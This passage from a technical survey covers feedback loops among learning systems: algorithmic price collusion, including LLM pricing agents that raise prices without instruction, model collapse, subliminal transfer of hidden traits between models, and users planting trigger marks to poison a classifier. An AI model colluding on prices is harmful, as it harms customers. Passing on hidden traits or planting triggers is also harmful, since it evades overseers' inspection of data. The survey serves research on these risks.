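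Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but didn't rise at adopting stations that had none. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption. If the software had only estimated demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, so the results suggest that it weakened competition, though they don't show how.

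Language models make such software easier to use. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learners often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model needs only written instructions and a record of past prices and sales. Its parameters needn't change, because the record in its prompt replaces new training data. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a public blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude, so sellers can already deploy such agents.

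Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small differences in the prompt's wording changed how high prices went, and prices were lower when the prompt added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning a model reduces collusion, using a "collusive" and a "competitive" prompt, with two GPT-4o agents as the baseline.

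Most of these experiments use nearly identical agents, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. It examines what happens when competing agents differ, for example in patience. Suppose two sellers split a monopoly profit of 1 equally each round. A seller that undercuts the other gets the whole profit once, and then neither earns anything. If a seller values next round's profit at δ times this round's, continued sharing is worth ½/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as undercutting earns when δ is at least ½. A seller with a δ of 0.4 would undercut even a very patient rival unless it received at least 60% of the profit. Differences between agents can therefore break up collusion. But many real sellers may use the same few language models with similar prompts, which would make identical agents a reasonable approximation.

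### Collusion or a side effect of learning

Prices can also stay high because the software has learned too little. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Each seller's software stores only the latest profit from each price. After a period of low prices, both happen to try the high price in the same round. Their records now show 10 for the high price and 6 for the low one, so both keep charging the high price. Neither seller's records show that it could earn 14 by cutting its price alone. Neither is threatening the other, and one random trial of the low price could end the arrangement.

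Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by Mistake*, argue that much apparent collusion among Q-learners arises in a similar way. When they let the learners explore more thoroughly, prices became more competitive. They also found that more sophisticated algorithms could exploit the apparently collusive ones, so high prices may not last long in a market with varied software.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supracompetitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, describe another route, in which sellers' price experiments become correlated. In the two-firm example, when prices move together, the effect of a firm's own price on its demand looks like 0.3 instead of 0.6. A firm that believed this estimate would charge 6.25 instead of the Nash price of 5.26. The higher price maximizes the firms' joint profit, though neither firm has tried to cooperate.

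In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the rival responded to a forced price cut in a way that made the cut unprofitable. That is evidence against these explanations in their case, since software that had merely failed to explore would not be expected to respond that way. The petrol-station margins don't show which explanation is right, because stale estimates, correlated experiments and learned punishment could each produce higher margins only where both stations use the software. Customers pay more in every case, but the cause matters for competition law, where the usual test is whether there was an agreement. It also matters for the remedy, since more exploration would correct a stale estimate but might not stop software that has learned to punish price cuts.

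### Two banks with several possible outcomes

In *Multi-Agent Performative Prediction Beyond the Insensitivity Assumption*, Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) study competition in which the data can change abruptly. Two banks each choose an interest rate and a minimum probability of repayment, and borrowers take the cheapest loan they qualify for. If one bank charges slightly less than the other, it gets every borrower who qualifies at both, so the sensitivity used in the retraining tests has no finite limit. The reflexivity test of Mahrous and Di Pietro also assumes that a learner can choose any parameter values, whereas these banks choose from a short list.

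For a loan of 1 at interest rate γ, a bank's expected payoff from a borrower who repays with probability y is

(1 + γ)y − (1 − y) = (2 + γ)y − 1

so it should accept anyone with y above 1/(2 + γ). This formula counts the repaid loan as income without first subtracting the money lent, which makes the cut-offs unrealistically low.

In one of their settings, a lenient bank charges 80% and accepts anyone with at least a 36% chance of repaying, and a strict bank charges 40% and requires 42%. With the paper's distribution of borrowers, in which most people are unlikely to repay, a bank's payoff per 1,000 people is:

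| | Rival is lenient | Rival is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Bank is lenient | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Bank is strict | 16.8 | 8.4 |

Each bank does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria without randomisation. Banks earn more than twice as much when both are lenient, but borrowers who would have qualified with a strict bank pay 80% interest instead of 40%.

Wang and colleagues let both banks choose their policies at random, with a weight on each policy. The banks update these weights much as the hedge funds did, but according to each policy's payoff. In this example, both banks become lenient if each starts with more than about a 62% probability of being lenient, and both become strict if each starts below that. In the paper's simulations, banks that started at 90% and 80% became lenient, and banks that started with more evenly spread weights became strict.

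For other distributions of borrowers, the stable outcome has one lenient bank and one strict one, and the starting weights determine which is which. If both banks start with identical weights and take small enough steps, they settle on the same random mixture. The simulations also converged when the banks estimated their payoffs from a single borrower per round. But with three interest rates and three cut-offs, the banks cycled endlessly on some specially constructed distributions.

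### Which outcomes the theory could have forecast

In the bank example, anyone who knew the distribution of borrowers could have listed the equilibria and calculated the 62% threshold. To forecast the outcome, they would also have needed the banks' starting weights, which an outsider would rarely know. Similarly, the equations for the two advertisers show that one of them will probably take both slots, but which one depends on a small difference at the start.

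For larger groups of advertisers, knowing who competes for which slots may be enough to forecast a cycle. Once bids are chaotic, only averages are predictable, such as advertisers' average return and the guaranteed half of liquid welfare.

Pricing software is harder to forecast. The theory of retraining explains how two firms that misjudge their own influence can end up charging a cartel's price. But it would not have let anyone predict that Q-learners would learn to punish price cuts, or that margins would rise by 28% where both petrol stations used software. Nor can it be used to calculate how much a sentence about undercutting in a language model's prompt will change the price, so a seller or regulator has to run the agents to find out.

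## Language models trained on one another's output

The pricing agents in those experiments kept the same parameters, but new generations of language models train partly on text that earlier models wrote. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a huge amount of text, much of it scraped from the web. People use these models to write web pages, archives such as Common Crawl copy the pages, and companies train their next models on the archives. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviewed what companies had published about their training data. Many companies used the same sources, and for each update they tended to add newly scraped text to their old data. Some developers also train on another company's output on purpose. Orca, for example, learned from answers that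 ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote.

A model trained only on its own output gets back its own mistakes and omissions. Text from other models adds different mistakes, but also information the first model lacked. The web is a shared dataset in the sense of the first section, and a company's influence on it depends on how much of the text its models write. A company that scrapes the web doesn't choose whose answers it copies, unlike a learner that probes its peers.

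### How much web text is machine-made

Estimates of the AI-written share of new online text range from about a third to a half. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them and ran the longest paragraph of each through the Pangram detector. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, ran 55,400 dated articles through three detectors and counted those that were mainly AI-written.

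Other researchers studied the mix of old and new pages online at a given time. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Visokay, Pan and colleagues used 5.1 million pages in all languages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They used pages that predate ChatGPT to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human text, and texts of known origin to estimate how often the detectors miss AI text, then corrected the totals for both errors.

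| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | About 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
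| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprisingly large, since both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues leave out very short pages and correct for AI text that the detectors miss, but it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. The Graphite and Pew Research Center estimates of newer text cover only pages with a publication date. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had one, and those may not be typical of the web.

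Graphite's estimated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues' estimated share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays flat, because new pages keep joining old ones, but this doesn't explain why the rise sped up.

These figures don't measure the share of AI text in training sets. Companies filter what they scrape, and AI text is less common on the most-linked sites (12%) than on the least-linked ones (27%). The studies also don't identify which model wrote a page, so we can't use them to estimate how much each company's model learns from each of the others.

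### One model: collapse and accumulation

Researchers first studied a single model that trains on its own output. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that such a model degrades if synthetic data replace the real data in each generation. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts how rare events vanish from the model's output, which becomes less varied. Researchers call this model collapse.

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose real data have a variance of 1, and a model consists of the mean and variance of 100 data points. Each later generation trains on 100 points drawn from the previous generation's fitted curve. Points lie slightly closer to their own sample's mean than to the true one, so each fit loses 1% of the variance on average. The expected variance is 0.99 after one generation, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. The lost variance becomes random drift in the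 mean. Eventually, the model produces nearly identical values, typically about one standard deviation of the real data away from the true mean.

If each generation trains on all the data so far, including the original 100 points, the expected variance falls by only about 1/k² percent in generation k, because the new points are a shrinking part of the pool. The sum of 1/k² over all generations is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected variance never falls below 0.98. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that accumulating data also keeps the error bounded in less artificial settings, and Vu and colleagues cite later work that found the π²/6 limit for a wide range of models.

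A model may stop improving even if its error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that when as little as 0.1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop helping.

### Several models that share a pool

Vu and colleagues extend this to several companies. Each company first trains on public data and its own private data. In later rounds, it gives a weight of 1 − α to this original data and α to new text, which comes equally from all the companies' latest models. Vu and colleagues solve the linear regression case exactly.

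For example, two companies each estimate one number, with α equal to one half. Their own data alone would give estimates of 0 and 4. After one round of mixing, the estimates become 1 and 3 and stay there, so the difference between the models is halved.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why the data differed. If both companies were measuring the same thing with independent errors of equal size, mixing cuts the variance of each company's error by 37.5%. If the right answers were 0 and 4, perhaps because the companies serve different countries, both models are now wrong by 1. If both datasets contain the same error, mixing does not remove it.

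Mixing can also give a model knowledge it lacked. Suppose company 1 has no data on some subject and its estimate starts at 0, while company 2's data give the correct answer, 4. As company 1 trains on the pool, its estimate goes from 0 to 2, 2.5 and 2.9, and eventually approaches 4. Company 2's estimate drops from 4 to 3 in the first round, because the pool contains company 1's wrong answers, and then recovers. But if both companies discard their original data, so that α is 1, both estimates go to 2. Nothing then pulls them back to 4, and sampling errors build up without limit.

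Vu and colleagues found similar effects in three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model. They trained one copy on school mathematics and two on science questions, then ran 15 rounds of mixing. Without synthetic data, one model had a loss of about 3 on a task where the model specialising in that task had a loss of about 2. When synthetic data received half the weight, the first model's loss also fell to about 2, and the models became almost equally good at each task. However, each model's synthetic text began with questions from its private dataset, so the text probably contained more of the model's speciality than ordinary web pages would.

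More models can also slow collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round, they pooled everything the models wrote, shuffled it and divided it equally again. A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best for the first two or three rounds, since it had the most data, but deteriorated quickly after that. Four models predicted it best on average over the ten rounds. Sixteen models started badly but improved. With larger models, the single model collapsed faster, and having several models still helped when a tenth of the data in each round was real.

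Each extra model leaves less data for the others, as with the competing predictors of Ginart and colleagues, so an intermediate number of models works best. The experiment mostly replaced old text with new, which makes collapse more likely than it is for companies that keep their old data.

In practice, models don't all train on the same mix of data. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use a table in which entry (i, j) is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j. They multiply each row by a factor for how strongly that model's retraining amplifies a disturbance in its data. As with the reflexivity matrix, the system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if the spectral radius of the resulting table is below 1.

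In this theory, a disturbance can keep growing only if it travels in a loop, which may be as short as one model training on its own output. A small developer that copies a large one inherits its errors, but doesn't make the system less stable unless the small developer's text gets into the large one's training data. Wei and colleagues also prove that mixing reduces how far apart the models can be at equilibrium. Their experiments on artificial data and small images are consistent with this, but they didn't test language models.

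Evidence from real text is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were about a third more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, but found no significant sign that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or its writing style more uniform. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared 70 million claims from 27 language models and found that the diversity of claims had risen substantially over three years. Homogenising effects may exist, but other changes in how companies build models have so far outweighed them on that measure.

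### What survives repeated retraining

Real data hold these systems in place because they don't depend on the models. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, applies the same idea to predictions in general. Suppose the average outcome for a case with features x is

αf\*(x) + βh(x)

where h is the deployed model and f\* is the stable signal, meaning the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect. The numbers α and β are the strengths of the two parts. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality. The prediction matters as well, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions.

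The learner minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Each round of retraining then gives

new f = (αf\* + βf) / (1 + δ)

The main theorem is that retraining converges from any starting point to αf\*/(1 + δ − β) if α is positive and β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The learner chooses δ, so it can set a penalty large enough for retraining to converge however strong the feedback is. Without the penalty, β would have to be below 1.

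The predictions end up with the right relative size but the wrong absolute size. For example, if α is 0.1, β is 2 and δ is 4, the predictions for two videos with qualities of 6 and 3 settle at 0.2 and 0.1, which is the right ratio. But people watch for 1.0 and 0.5, five times as long as predicted. The predictions are good enough for ranking videos, but not for telling an advertiser how many minutes to expect.

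Even the ranking is guaranteed to be preserved only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose the stable parts of two videos' watch times are 0.6 and 0.5, β is 0.5 for the first and 1.2 for the second, and δ is 1. The predictions settle at 0.40 and 0.63, so the second video ranks first because prominence helps it more. The theorem also applies whether or not the stable signal is desirable, so a lasting weakness for clickbait would survive retraining as well as quality does.

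For language models, the stable signal is the distribution of real text. If a share λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text, the model's distance from that distribution is multiplied by λ each round. With 90% synthetic data, the distance falls to a tenth of its initial value in 22 rounds.

Keeping all the old data prevents collapse, but the company then corrects errors far more slowly because early mistakes stay in the pool. Suppose only 10% of the data it adds each round are real, and the original pool was as large as one round's additions. The error after t rounds is then roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so reducing it to a tenth takes more than ten billion rounds.

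These calculations assume that a model reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly, so they leave out the sampling error that made the bell curve collapse. In Hardt's equations, a model that trains only on its own output never changes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Models can also influence each other in ways that a reader of the data would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", another copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student then often named owls as its favourite animal.

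Their explanation is that when the teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student picks up other traits as well. They found no such transfer between different base models.

Later experiments did find the effect, but it was much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

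| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to general instructions became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, a skill the teacher had learned. A student from a different model family reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and the part of this direction that affects unrelated text is mostly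 specific to that model.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Most of these experiments train a low-rank adapter (usually LoRA), which is a small set of added parameters, and leave the original parameters unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in its training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% before training.

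*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is not an artifact. After training on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. But with far more data, training all the parameters also passed on the trait, and penalties that kept a student close to its original parameters strengthened the transfer. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without an adapter. So the effect doesn't require adapters, although they make it much easier to produce.

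Ordinary web text seems to transmit these traits poorly, since it mixes the output of many models with human writing. The risk is greater when a company trains a new model on large amounts of text from a closely related model, or when several developers start from the same open model and train on the output of one another's models.

### How far the equilibrium theory carries over

The parts of the theory that depend only on how data mix should apply to large language models, whatever their architecture. Training on a common pool tends to make models more alike, real data move their output back towards real text, and errors the models share don't cancel out.

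The numerical tests are much less reliable. Wei and colleagues assume that an equilibrium exists and that, near it, each model's fit to its real data gets worse whichever way its parameters change. Neural networks typically violate the second assumption, because many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Even if it held, using the tests requires knowing how much each model trains on the output of each of the others, and there are no public data on this.

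A more basic problem is that the theory treats the next model as the best fit to the data, so the data alone determine it. But when Feng and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the cat-loving teacher's lists of numbers, the effects were very different depending on whether they trained a small adapter or all the parameters. To forecast what a model will pick up from another's text, one also needs to know how its developer trains it. Hardt's penalty on large predictions makes a feedback loop settle, but a penalty on changes to the parameters made hidden traits pass on more easily. A company therefore can't assume that a method which stabilises retraining also limits what its models inherit.

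The first few rounds may also matter more than the theory's long-run results. The GPT family took almost five years to reach its fourth main version and the Llama family a little over two, and their developers changed the size, data and training methods along the way. But a few generations of good results don't rule out a later collapse, as Hodel and West found with a single model.

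## Ways to steer the outcome

A learner can sometimes settle a market without knowing how people respond and without anyone's help. Instead of deploying the new best fit, it moves only part of the way there:

new model = (1 − s) × current model + s × best fit to the latest data

In the pricing example with a cross-price effect of 0.5, full retraining made the gap between the two prices grow by 10% a round. If both firms instead move only halfway to their retrained prices (s = ½), the gap shrinks to 0.05 of its size each round, and an error shared by both prices shrinks to 0.45 of its size. The market then settles at 9.09, the same stable price as before, because a firm whose price is already the best fit doesn't change it, whatever s is. The market also settles if only firm 1 goes halfway and firm 2 keeps retraining in full, with errors shrinking to about 0.73 of their size per round in the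 long run.

If full retraining multiplies an error by λ, partial retraining multiplies it by

1 − s(1 − λ)

The gap between the prices has λ = −1.1. Each full step overshoots the stable point and lands slightly further away on the other side, so half a step lands close to it. The two forecasters who push up the quantity they predict have λ = 1.2. Half steps reduce this to 1.1, and no positive step size s brings it below 1. Smaller steps slow the runaway but can't stop it, because the best fit is further from the equilibrium than the current forecast is.

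Partial updates should help if successive changes in the log of deployed models reverse direction, but not if they keep growing in the same direction. Half steps can handle an overshoot of up to three times the original error. If growing influence pushes the overshoot past that, for example because more learners join, changes will again reverse direction without shrinking, and the learner will need a smaller step s.

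Small steps also make a learner slower to adapt to changes in the outside world. With s = 0.1, the two firms would need 20 rounds to correct 90% of a shared error, compared with three rounds at s = ½. If outcomes change abruptly with the forecast, there may be no stable model to approach. As with the alternating forecast, the warning sign is a deployed model that barely moves while the best fit to each new batch stays far from it.

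### Penalties that hold a model in place

Penalising a learner for moving away from a reference model can also stop a runaway. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that adding (k/2) × (distance from the reference)² to a learner's loss raises its curvature by k. This shrinks the learner's row of the reflexivity matrix, so a large enough k makes any system with finite entries pass the test. But the penalty changes what the learner optimises, so it generally moves the equilibrium.

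The table uses k = 1 and a reference of zero. The factors show how much errors grow or shrink per round in the long run.

| What the learners do | Two firms: factor | Two firms: price | Two forecasters: factor | Two forecasters: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain in full | 1.10 | Doesn't settle | 1.20 | Doesn't settle |
| Both go halfway | 0.45 | 9.09 | 1.10 | Doesn't settle |
| One goes halfway | 0.73 | 9.09 | 1.14 | Doesn't settle |
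| Both add the penalty | 0.55 | 4.76 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The penalty makes both systems settle, but it moves their equilibria. The firms' price falls by almost half, and the forecasters predict 1.25 for a quantity that comes out at 2.5. A lasting error in one direction is the sign that a penalty is keeping a model from fitting the data. A better reference reduces the shift. With a reference price of 8, the firms would settle at 8.57. If the reference is always the current model, the penalty in these examples amounts to a partial update, with s = 1/(1 + k). It then leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but it can no longer make the forecasters settle.

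The burden of stabilising the system can also fall on one forecaster. If only one adds the penalty, the system still settles, with a factor of 0.9, and the outcome is 10. The forecaster with the penalty predicts 5, while the other predicts exactly 10. The forecaster that stabilises the system therefore looks incompetent and would be tempted to drop the penalty.

### Learners that count their own influence

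Partial updates lead to a stable equilibrium, where each learner still ignores how its model moves its own data. A learner that takes this into account is looking for a Nash equilibrium instead. Narang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one, and that simple gradient methods can find it, under two conditions. First, the combined ratio from their retraining test (call it r, using the lowest curvature among the learners) must be below ½ instead of 1. The second condition concerns steering, the part of each learner's slope that comes from moving its data. Hold the models inside the loss functions fixed, let the deployed models x change only the data, and let H(x) be the list of resulting slopes. Then for any two sets of models x and x′,

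(H(x) − H(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ 0

Under this condition, steering must not, on balance, pull the learners further in the direction they have already moved. The condition holds automatically in the pricing example because H doesn't depend on x. For two similar platforms that each publish a single election forecast, it holds if the rival's forecast shifts the vote no more than the platform's own does.

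The proof bounds how fast the slopes of the losses rise as the models change. With the data fixed, the slopes rise by at least the curvature γ per unit of change in the models. The data's response can reduce this rate by up to rγ, and steering can reduce it by up to another rγ because its strength depends on the model inside the loss. The slopes therefore still rise at a rate of at least (1 − 2r)γ, which is positive when r is below ½. A game whose slopes always rise like this is strongly monotone and can have only one Nash equilibrium.

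These conditions are strict, and failing them doesn't rule out finding an equilibrium. The original pricing example, with r = 0.95, fails the first condition but has a single Nash equilibrium that is easy to find.

Narang and colleagues give three methods, which differ in what a learner has to know.

- With the derivative-free method, a learner knows only its own loss. In each round it deploys its model with a small random change, sees how large the loss is, and moves against the change in proportion to that loss. These steps are very noisy, but on average they point downhill.
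- With known influence, the response is linear and each learner knows how its own model shifts its own data. Firm 1 in the pricing example would use the slope x₁ − z₁ + 0.6x₁. It doesn't need to know the effect of its rival's price, because the demand it observes, z₁, already includes it.
- The adaptive method also assumes a linear response, but learners estimate their influence as they go. Each round they collect one sample under the current models and another with random noise added to the models. The difference between the samples, compared with the noise, improves the estimate, and each learner then takes a step as if the estimate were correct.

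Here d is the total number of parameters, and ε is the target for the expected squared distance from the equilibrium. The last column omits constants that depend on the problem, so it is useful only for comparison.

| Method | Rounds needed | With d = 20 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free | d²/ε² | 4,000,000 |
| Known influence | d/ε | 2,000 |
| Adaptive | d/ε | 2,000 |

A ride-hailing company can change its prices every few minutes, so 2,000 rounds may be realistic, but a bank that retrains every quarter would need 500 years to complete them.

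When firms anticipate their own influence, prices can settle even in a market where retraining fails to stabilize them. With the cross-price effect of 0.5, each firm charges (10 + 0.5 × rival's price)/2.2, so errors shrink to 0.23 of their size each round and the price settles at 5.88. Each firm then earns 38.1, less than the 41.3 it would earn at the stable price of 9.09, so customers gain more from anticipation than the firms do.

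Anticipation makes the two forecasters' errors grow faster. Each one looks for the forecast that will come true given what the other publishes, which is 2.5 + 1.5 × the other's forecast. Errors then grow by half every round instead of by a fifth. Each forecaster can estimate its own influence perfectly and still help drive both forecasts away from the values at which both would come true.

A more common failure is that a learner misestimates its influence on the data, or the data doesn't respond linearly, and the learners may then settle somewhere that isn't a Nash equilibrium. A learner can check for this by making small random changes to its own model while the others keep theirs fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, equal changes in opposite directions should give almost the same loss. If one direction is clearly better, the learner is wrong about its influence.

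### What anticipation gained in the ride-share simulation

Narang and colleagues tried their methods on the simulated Uber and Lyft market described earlier. Each company chose how much its price in each of eleven parts of Boston differed from a base fare of $10. Its loss was minus half its revenue from these differences, plus a small penalty on large differences. Prices in one location didn't affect demand in another.

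From twenty random starting points in the simulated market, the adaptive method, which has to learn a company's influence, approached the Nash equilibrium about as fast as the method with known influence. Both were faster than the derivative-free method. However, the simulated response was exactly linear, as the adaptive method assumes.

The combined payoff at the Nash equilibrium was only about 8% higher than at the stable equilibrium. Because the assumed demand response was so rough, a long programme of price experiments would be hard to justify on this evidence alone.

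When a company in the simulation accounted for its own influence but not its rival's, both companies earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. This is probably because a company that ignores its rival's higher prices underestimates its own demand and charges too little. In most locations, moving to the Nash equilibrium raised prices and reduced the number of rides, so passengers paid for at least part of the companies' gain.

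### Paying learners to change equilibrium

Some systems have several equilibria, and learners may settle at a bad one. The two banks described earlier could both become lenient and charge 80% interest, or both become strict and charge 40%. Suppose a public body prefers the strict outcome because most borrowers pay less, though some of the riskiest can no longer get loans.

The public body could promise to pay a strict bank, for every 1,000 people, 2.3 if its rival is lenient and 0.1 if its rival is also strict. With these payments, a bank with a lenient rival earns 19.1 by being strict and 19.0 by being lenient. A bank with a strict rival earns 8.5 by being strict and 4.8 by being lenient. Each bank therefore does better by being strict whatever the other does, and once both are strict, the public body pays only 0.1 to each.

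Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) prove in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* that, in general, a mediator can steer players to a target equilibrium by paying them. In each of T rounds, the mediator watches the players choose from a fixed list of actions and may pay them but not fine them. If the game's payoffs are between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player who makes the target choice α if everyone else does too, and 1 + α if anyone doesn't. The proof assumes only that the players have no regret when the payments are included in their payoffs. If n players each have a total regret of at most R(T), the mediator sets α to √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T. The average payment to each player and the distance from the target are then both at most 2√ε.

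Total regret typically grows like √T, so both quantities shrink like 1/T^(1/4). To cut them to a tenth, the mediator needs 10,000 times as many rounds. The average payment goes to zero, but total payments keep growing, roughly like T^(3/4).

No fixed total budget can guarantee success. A player with no regret may still have a growing number of bad rounds, as long as their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero. Players could therefore take the money until it ran out and then return to the old equilibrium. A mediator that knows more about the learners may be able to stop paying. In the bank simulation, both banks move towards the strict policy on their own once each is lenient less than 62% of the time, so a temporary subsidy would probably be enough.

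The mediator also has to know the payoffs and see what everyone does. If the players move in turn and the mediator sees only the moves they actually made, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for every game. The mediator may have to reward a choice at a point that play rarely reaches, and a rare reward has to be large. If the target equilibrium involves random choices, payments alone may fail, and the mediator then has to recommend actions as well.

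Payments can also fail if the learners have learned to cooperate. Even with the promised payments, two lenient banks earn 19.0 each, while two strict banks earn 8.5 each. Software like the Q-learners that punished price cuts might keep both banks lenient, even though either could gain a little in any one round by turning strict. The mediator would notice that the banks' choices weren't moving towards the target. If only one bank turned strict, the mediator would keep paying the larger amount. A platform that changes what it pays producers for influences them in a similar way, but it usually knows the payoffs much less well.

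### Agreements between learners

Learners could also coordinate directly. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that this may shift the stability threshold but don't prove it. In the pricing example, with the cross-price effect of 0.5, the firms can make their errors shrink by agreeing on a timetable, without agreeing on prices. If they take turns, and each waits to see demand under the other's new price before it retrains, errors shrink to 0.6 of their size over each full turn, although both firms still retrain in full. If one firm breaks the timetable, the old pattern of growing reversals should return. Taking turns doesn't help the forecasters, whose errors grow by 28% per full turn.

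If the firms agreed on the prices themselves, they would charge their joint optimum of 8.33 and each earn 41.7. Customers would pay 42% more than at the Nash equilibrium, and competition law generally forbids such agreements. Each firm would also be tempted to undercut the other, so a sudden price cut by one would be the first sign that the agreement was breaking down.

Sharing data is less clearly useful. Joint records of prices and sales would help each firm separate the effect of its own prices from that of its rival's, if the prices had varied independently. But shared training data can make services more alike, as in Su and Dean's experiments, and users who choose well then lose the benefit of specialised models. A learner that probes its rivals' predictions runs a similar risk, even without an agreement to share data. Increasingly similar errors across the learners' models would be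 a sign that the services are becoming more alike.

### Users who coordinate their data

Users can also change their data on purpose, and even a small group can have a large effect. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a group that makes up a share α of the people in a company's training data. For example, the group might be freelancers who want a platform's model to credit them with a certain skill. Each member adds the same rare, harmless mark to a résumé and changes the résumé's label to that skill. Most training examples with the mark now have that label, so a model that fits the data well learns to associate the two. Anyone who later adds the mark gets credit for the skill.

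If the company's model fits its data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least

1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the mark, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those data favour some other label. If one résumé in 10,000 has the mark by chance and Δ is 1, a group that supplies 0.1% of the résumés succeeds at least 90% of the time. Success depends on the group's size relative to the other data with the same mark, so a small group can succeed by choosing a mark that nobody else uses.

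Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform, using a language model that assigned ten IT skills. When members could change both the résumé and its label, they achieved almost perfect success with fewer than a hundred altered résumés. When they could change only the résumé, they needed a few hundred, because only members who already had the right label could strengthen the link between the mark and that label. Better-trained models were easier to steer. As long as the mark was unique, its position hardly mattered.

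Several groups may try this at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the formula to account for groups with other aims. Suppose two groups of equal size want different labels. If 5% of the second group's altered data happen to contain the first group's mark, the first group's guarantee falls by five percentage points. If both groups use the same mark, neither has any guarantee.

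*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends this to finite samples. Groups with the same mark and the same target label count as one large group. When groups use unrelated marks, each group's strength depends only on its own size, so splitting a movement into ten such groups leaves each with a tenth of the strength. The paper also finds that removing an existing association is harder than adding a new one, because the group has to outweigh everyone whose data support the association.

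In 120 comparisons with trained classifiers, the guarantee held in all but two. Both exceptions used a simple linear model that didn't suit the data. But the guarantees are very cautious. In one setting with two million records, a group needed more than 30,000 members to be sure of even a 10% success rate. The résumé experiment suggests much smaller groups can succeed in practice.

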